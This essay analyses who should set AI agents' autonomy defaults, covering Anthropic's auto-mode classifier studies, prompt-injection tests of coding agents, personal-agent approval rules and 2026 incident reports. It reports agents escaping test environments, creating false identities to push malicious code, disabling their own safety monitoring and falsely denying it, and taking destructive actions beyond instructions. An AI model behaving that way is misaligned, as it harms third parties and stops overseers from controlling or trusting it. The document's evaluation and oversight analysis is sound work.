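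AISI favors combining measures in training, safeguards, audits and access, while accepting that no current approach guarantees safety. In 2026, Washington debated a ban on Chinese models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. By Raschka's measure, a ban would now lengthen the lag from about three months to six for companies that obeyed it, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months further behind.

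Mozilla, which supports openness, gives examples of people commercial providers might never have served. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. AISI adds that companies can run open-weight models without sending data to a provider, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that even GLM-5.3's hacking abilities can help defenders.

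Open-weight models are also appealing in part because nobody can recall them. When the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, every customer lost access at once. Nobody could have cut off customers running downloaded copies.

Most of these benefits do not depend on immediate release, so a developer could publish a risky model later instead of never. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short to help defenders much. In the worked example with a 12-month repair time and a 4-month lag, a two-week delay would reduce the chance of disaster only from 55% to about 53%. An eight-month delay would eliminate the risk, but only if every other developer with an equally capable model also waited.

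## Do providers judge autonomy better than their users?

For separate harms like the PocketOS deletion, moving a decision from users to a provider helps only if the provider judges better. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which compared auto mode with human review before making auto mode Claude Code's default. It concluded that auto mode matched or beat human review on every measure it tested. But those tests mostly concern who is better at spotting a dangerous command, which is a narrower question than how much autonomy an agent should have.

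### A planted dangerous command

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

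They refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a person to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands here than auto mode alone, for a total of 943. The gain was small because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

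Users also grew less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

These errors look very different from those in the unilateralist's curse model. A decider with unbiased errors approves a harmful option less than half the time, whereas the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Many testers were probably not reading the prompts. Pooling such judgments would make things worse, because a majority of five testers voting independently would approve a dangerous command about 98% of the time.

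The study's main weakness is that the testers had little to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read a prompt more carefully than someone working on a stranger's project in a test environment. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

The danger was also clear from the commands themselves. In many real mistakes, such as deleting old branches on a shared server, the danger depends on what the user meant. Users have the advantage in those cases if they read the prompt. When Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the miss rate was higher, at 17%.

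The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's result is impressive mainly because the classifier rarely blocked harmless actions in that earlier test.

If the figures held in real use, auto mode would let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as human review. That would be a very large improvement where harms add up across commands, but much less reassuring where a single command could harm everyone. With an 11% miss rate and independent misses, the chance that at least one of 20 such commands gets through is about 90%.

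### Harm in real sessions

Evidence from real use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model then scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the ten-point severity scale, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

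Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

Auto mode was still optional, so these users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Those who chose it may have been more experienced or had different work to do. Some may have chosen it for long tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage in a single session. That would make auto mode look worse than it is.

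A bigger problem is that the shares cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions are flagged in each mode. Suppose developers ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 12 in each group did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic does not report how many sessions were flagged in each mode or what share of all sessions was flagged, so readers cannot rule this out.

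Anthropic also gains from the result. It reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes, which makes the product more valuable to customers. But the company seems to trust the classifier with its own work. In one internal session, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to a company drive failed. In another, it stopped Claude from shutting down processes across a computing cluster and carrying out queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

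### Better than a tired human, but good enough?

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

Willison worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, so that it works for the attacker instead of the user. In his example, a software package's instructions might tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, using a tool that steals data. Because the command looks like routine preparation, he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

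Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen auto mode, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. The results are good evidence that Anthropic can correct its mistakes, though Anthropic published them itself.

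Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The main decision is then what the agent can reach rather than who reviews its commands, and users and employers often know more about that access than the provider does. PocketOS's agent could not have erased the backups without credentials that allowed it to.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice fits its own data, in which users are far more willing to reject a whole plan than a single command. People may supervise well when a provider asks them about a few important decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

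### Providers do not perform equally well

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A company called Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The table gives the results Anthropic reports.

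| Product and mode | Models | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | None |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to auto mode, cut successful attacks by about 70%. But GPT-5.6 Sol with that protection was still more vulnerable to attacks than Claude in bypassPermissions. Most of the difference between the products therefore seems to come from the models, and the same permission setting can be much riskier with one provider than with another.

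Several conditions limit the comparison. Trajectory used the versions available on 17 July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results. Both products used Trajectory's own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI's model ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Anthropic's at a high setting.

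Trajectory had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. One might expect such attacks to work best on newer Claude models, so the newer models' resistance is more impressive. Anthropic may also have trained them to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7.

A model that scores zero may still pose some risk. If all 720 attempts against a model were independent, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But the attempts covered only 72 different scenarios, and repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one. Counting each scenario once raises that limit to about 4%.

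Even so, the gap between firms is large enough to affect the argument about leaving these decisions to a few of them. Treating five firms as equally good judges understates the danger if one of the five is much worse at securing its agents. Users can choose that firm without knowing its agents are less secure, and attackers can seek out its customers.

### What personal agents do unasked

Coding agents serve people who can usually read a command. Personal agents serve everyone else, so their providers' defaults may matter more.

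OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, and its user defines what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). When nobody has given it a task, a dot looks through connected apps for ways to help. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that this background work cannot change anything. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) includes an example from OpenAI in which a dot found that a tester had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved.

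Purchases need stronger confirmation. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users review the items and total, choose a card and approve the payment with a security check, such as a fingerprint or face scan. Users can still approve a bad purchase this way, but it takes more effort than clicking a button.

Meta's Muse, launched three weeks before dots, has similar limits. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. It can act without approval on tasks that Meta considers low-risk, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. A separate agent called Sentinel reviews whatever Muse tries to do on the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Sentinel can allow an action,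 block it or send it to the user.

| Agent | What it may do without approval | What needs approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's dots | Read connected apps in the background, and do whatever the user has allowed | Purchases; also sending an invoice or requesting a refund in OpenAI's examples |
| Meta's Muse | Tasks that Meta considers low-risk | Sending emails, making purchases and anything Sentinel refers to the user |
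| Work, from the French developer Mistral | Steps that change nothing in an outside system | Creating, changing, sending, posting or deleting anything in an outside system |

As Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes it, Work has the strictest rule of the three. It is also the easiest to understand, because a user can tell whether an action changes something. The provider judges which actions are "low-risk". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a similar choice for some connected apps, where users can have ChatGPT always ask, read without asking, or approve low-risk actions automatically. A user who picks the last option chooses to delegate but lets the provider decide how much.

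A stricter rule is safer only if people read what they approve. Techlicious warns that users may click through the approvals on Muse, ChatGPT's agent and Google's Gemini Spark. Anthropic's study supports that concern, although people probably read a request to spend money more carefully than a line of code.

OpenAI and Meta, like Anthropic, have put a second check between the agent and the outside world. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "a separate check before dots act", along with custom rules that users can write. Fatigue does not make such checks less reliable, as it does with people. But all of a provider's customers depend on the same check, so an attacker who finds a way past it can try the same method on all of them.

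### Is competition loosening the defaults?

Providers are giving agents more to do. Claude Code now uses a classifier where it used to ask the developer. Dots were off by default for Enterprise customers when they launched in September, but OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that they were now on by default. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI extended purchases to US subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan and let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords.

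The companies also expect this to continue. Steele reports that OpenAI wants to eventually give its agents more control over purchases. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Engadget that people have to get "more and more comfortable with giving it access to more". If commercial pressure makes both firms too optimistic about giving agents more control, they share a bias that weakens the case for letting a few firms decide.

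But the rules on spending money and sending messages have barely changed. When OpenAI introduced Operator, an early web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it said the agent should ask before submitting an order or sending an email, according to Futurism. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, required confirmation before "consequential actions". Nearly two years after Operator, Muse still asks before doing either, and dots need a fingerprint or face scan to buy anything. If competition were steadily loosening defaults, these confirmations would be an obvious thing to remove, because they interrupt the user just before the agent finishes the job.

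A written rule does not guarantee that an agent follows it. AARP, the American organization for older people, says that Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a *Washington Post* columnist. The protection a default offers can therefore improve or get worse even if its wording stays the same.

The timing of the launches is weak evidence of a race. Three weeks is too short to develop a product like dots in response to Muse, though it may be long enough to bring a launch forward. Sam Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI first limited dots to Pro subscribers because dots used so much computing power, and because a small launch would help everyone learn how people used them. OpenAI attributes December's expansion to greater efficiency. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that, less than a day before the launch, OpenAI had delayed a newer model,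 GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI was willing to withhold a stronger model even while competing for the same customers.

Providers have loosened the default limits on coding agents. For personal agents, they have mostly kept the confirmations but expanded what the agents can reach and how often they act without being asked. As a result, an unchanged rule about purchases covers a smaller share of what the agent does. Competition may explain some of this, but so may better models and the evidence that people stop reading confirmation prompts. It would be more worrying if a provider dropped a confirmation soon after a rival did, without new evidence that it was safe.

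### When developers and testers delegate

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 did not involve ordinary customers. A cap on customers' agents does not restrict the agents a provider runs itself or the special versions it gives trusted testers.

AISI discovered such a case on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks across 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 of these unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

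In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The rates are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way, because the test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended route. AISI also cannot yet tell when the agent understood that its targets were real.

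They are better evidence about expert judgment. AISI's job is to assess these models, yet it gave them more freedom than it should have. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to stop an agent during the test. The activity began on 25 July, three days before a general security alert revealed it. Staff then ended every run within an hour. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default in these tests.

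A person stopped the worst attempt, even though human reviewers did poorly in Anthropic's study. The maintainer was examining one suspicious contribution to a project they cared about, while the study's testers were clicking through dozens of prompts in a project that wasn't theirs. AISI still warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

Providers have made similar mistakes. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing conditions, reached the internet and hacked several organizations. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, a total that matches AISI's count by coincidence. Most of these cases dated from May or June. Later that month, ABC News' *OpenAI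 says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases, and the companies that disclose the most may look worst as a result. But the cases undermine the idea that better information reliably leads providers to better decisions about autonomy. OpenAI knew more about its agents than any customer could, and it still gave some of them enough freedom to interfere with its safeguards.

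They also add deciders beyond the firms themselves. If each of five firms had 100 research teams that could set their own agents' limits, there would be 500 deciders, enough for a roughly even chance of a wrong grant in the earlier example. Those teams may also have stronger models and fewer safeguards than any customer. A firm that limits its customers' agents but lets each team set its own limits has therefore centralized the decision less than it seems.

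Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told UKTN that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough". He called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the start. These would have to apply to a provider's own staff as well as its customers.

### Who checks the providers

AISI plans to have the nonprofit METR independently review its incident. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto the reports.

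OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire. The last two study the inner workings of AI models. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors with this kind of access are well placed to examine how a company uses its own agents, which outsiders otherwise learn about mainly when the company discloses an incident. It is less clear that they will examine product defaults, because each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope and can review the permissions of dots only if that scope includes them. The power to publish is also weaker than the power to stop a release, since an assessor might criticize a default only after millions of people had started using it.

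Outsiders can usefully test a default before it ships. In the case of auto mode, Apollo's attacks led directly to a stronger classifier. But Anthropic decided what to test, what to publish and whether the results were good enough. An embedded assessor could start with the missing numbers, such as how many sessions in each mode Anthropic's safety systems flagged. A provider could also randomly assign new users one default or the other for a few weeks and let the assessor compare the harm per task. That would test the provider's judgment against its users' on the users' own projects, where both have something to lose.
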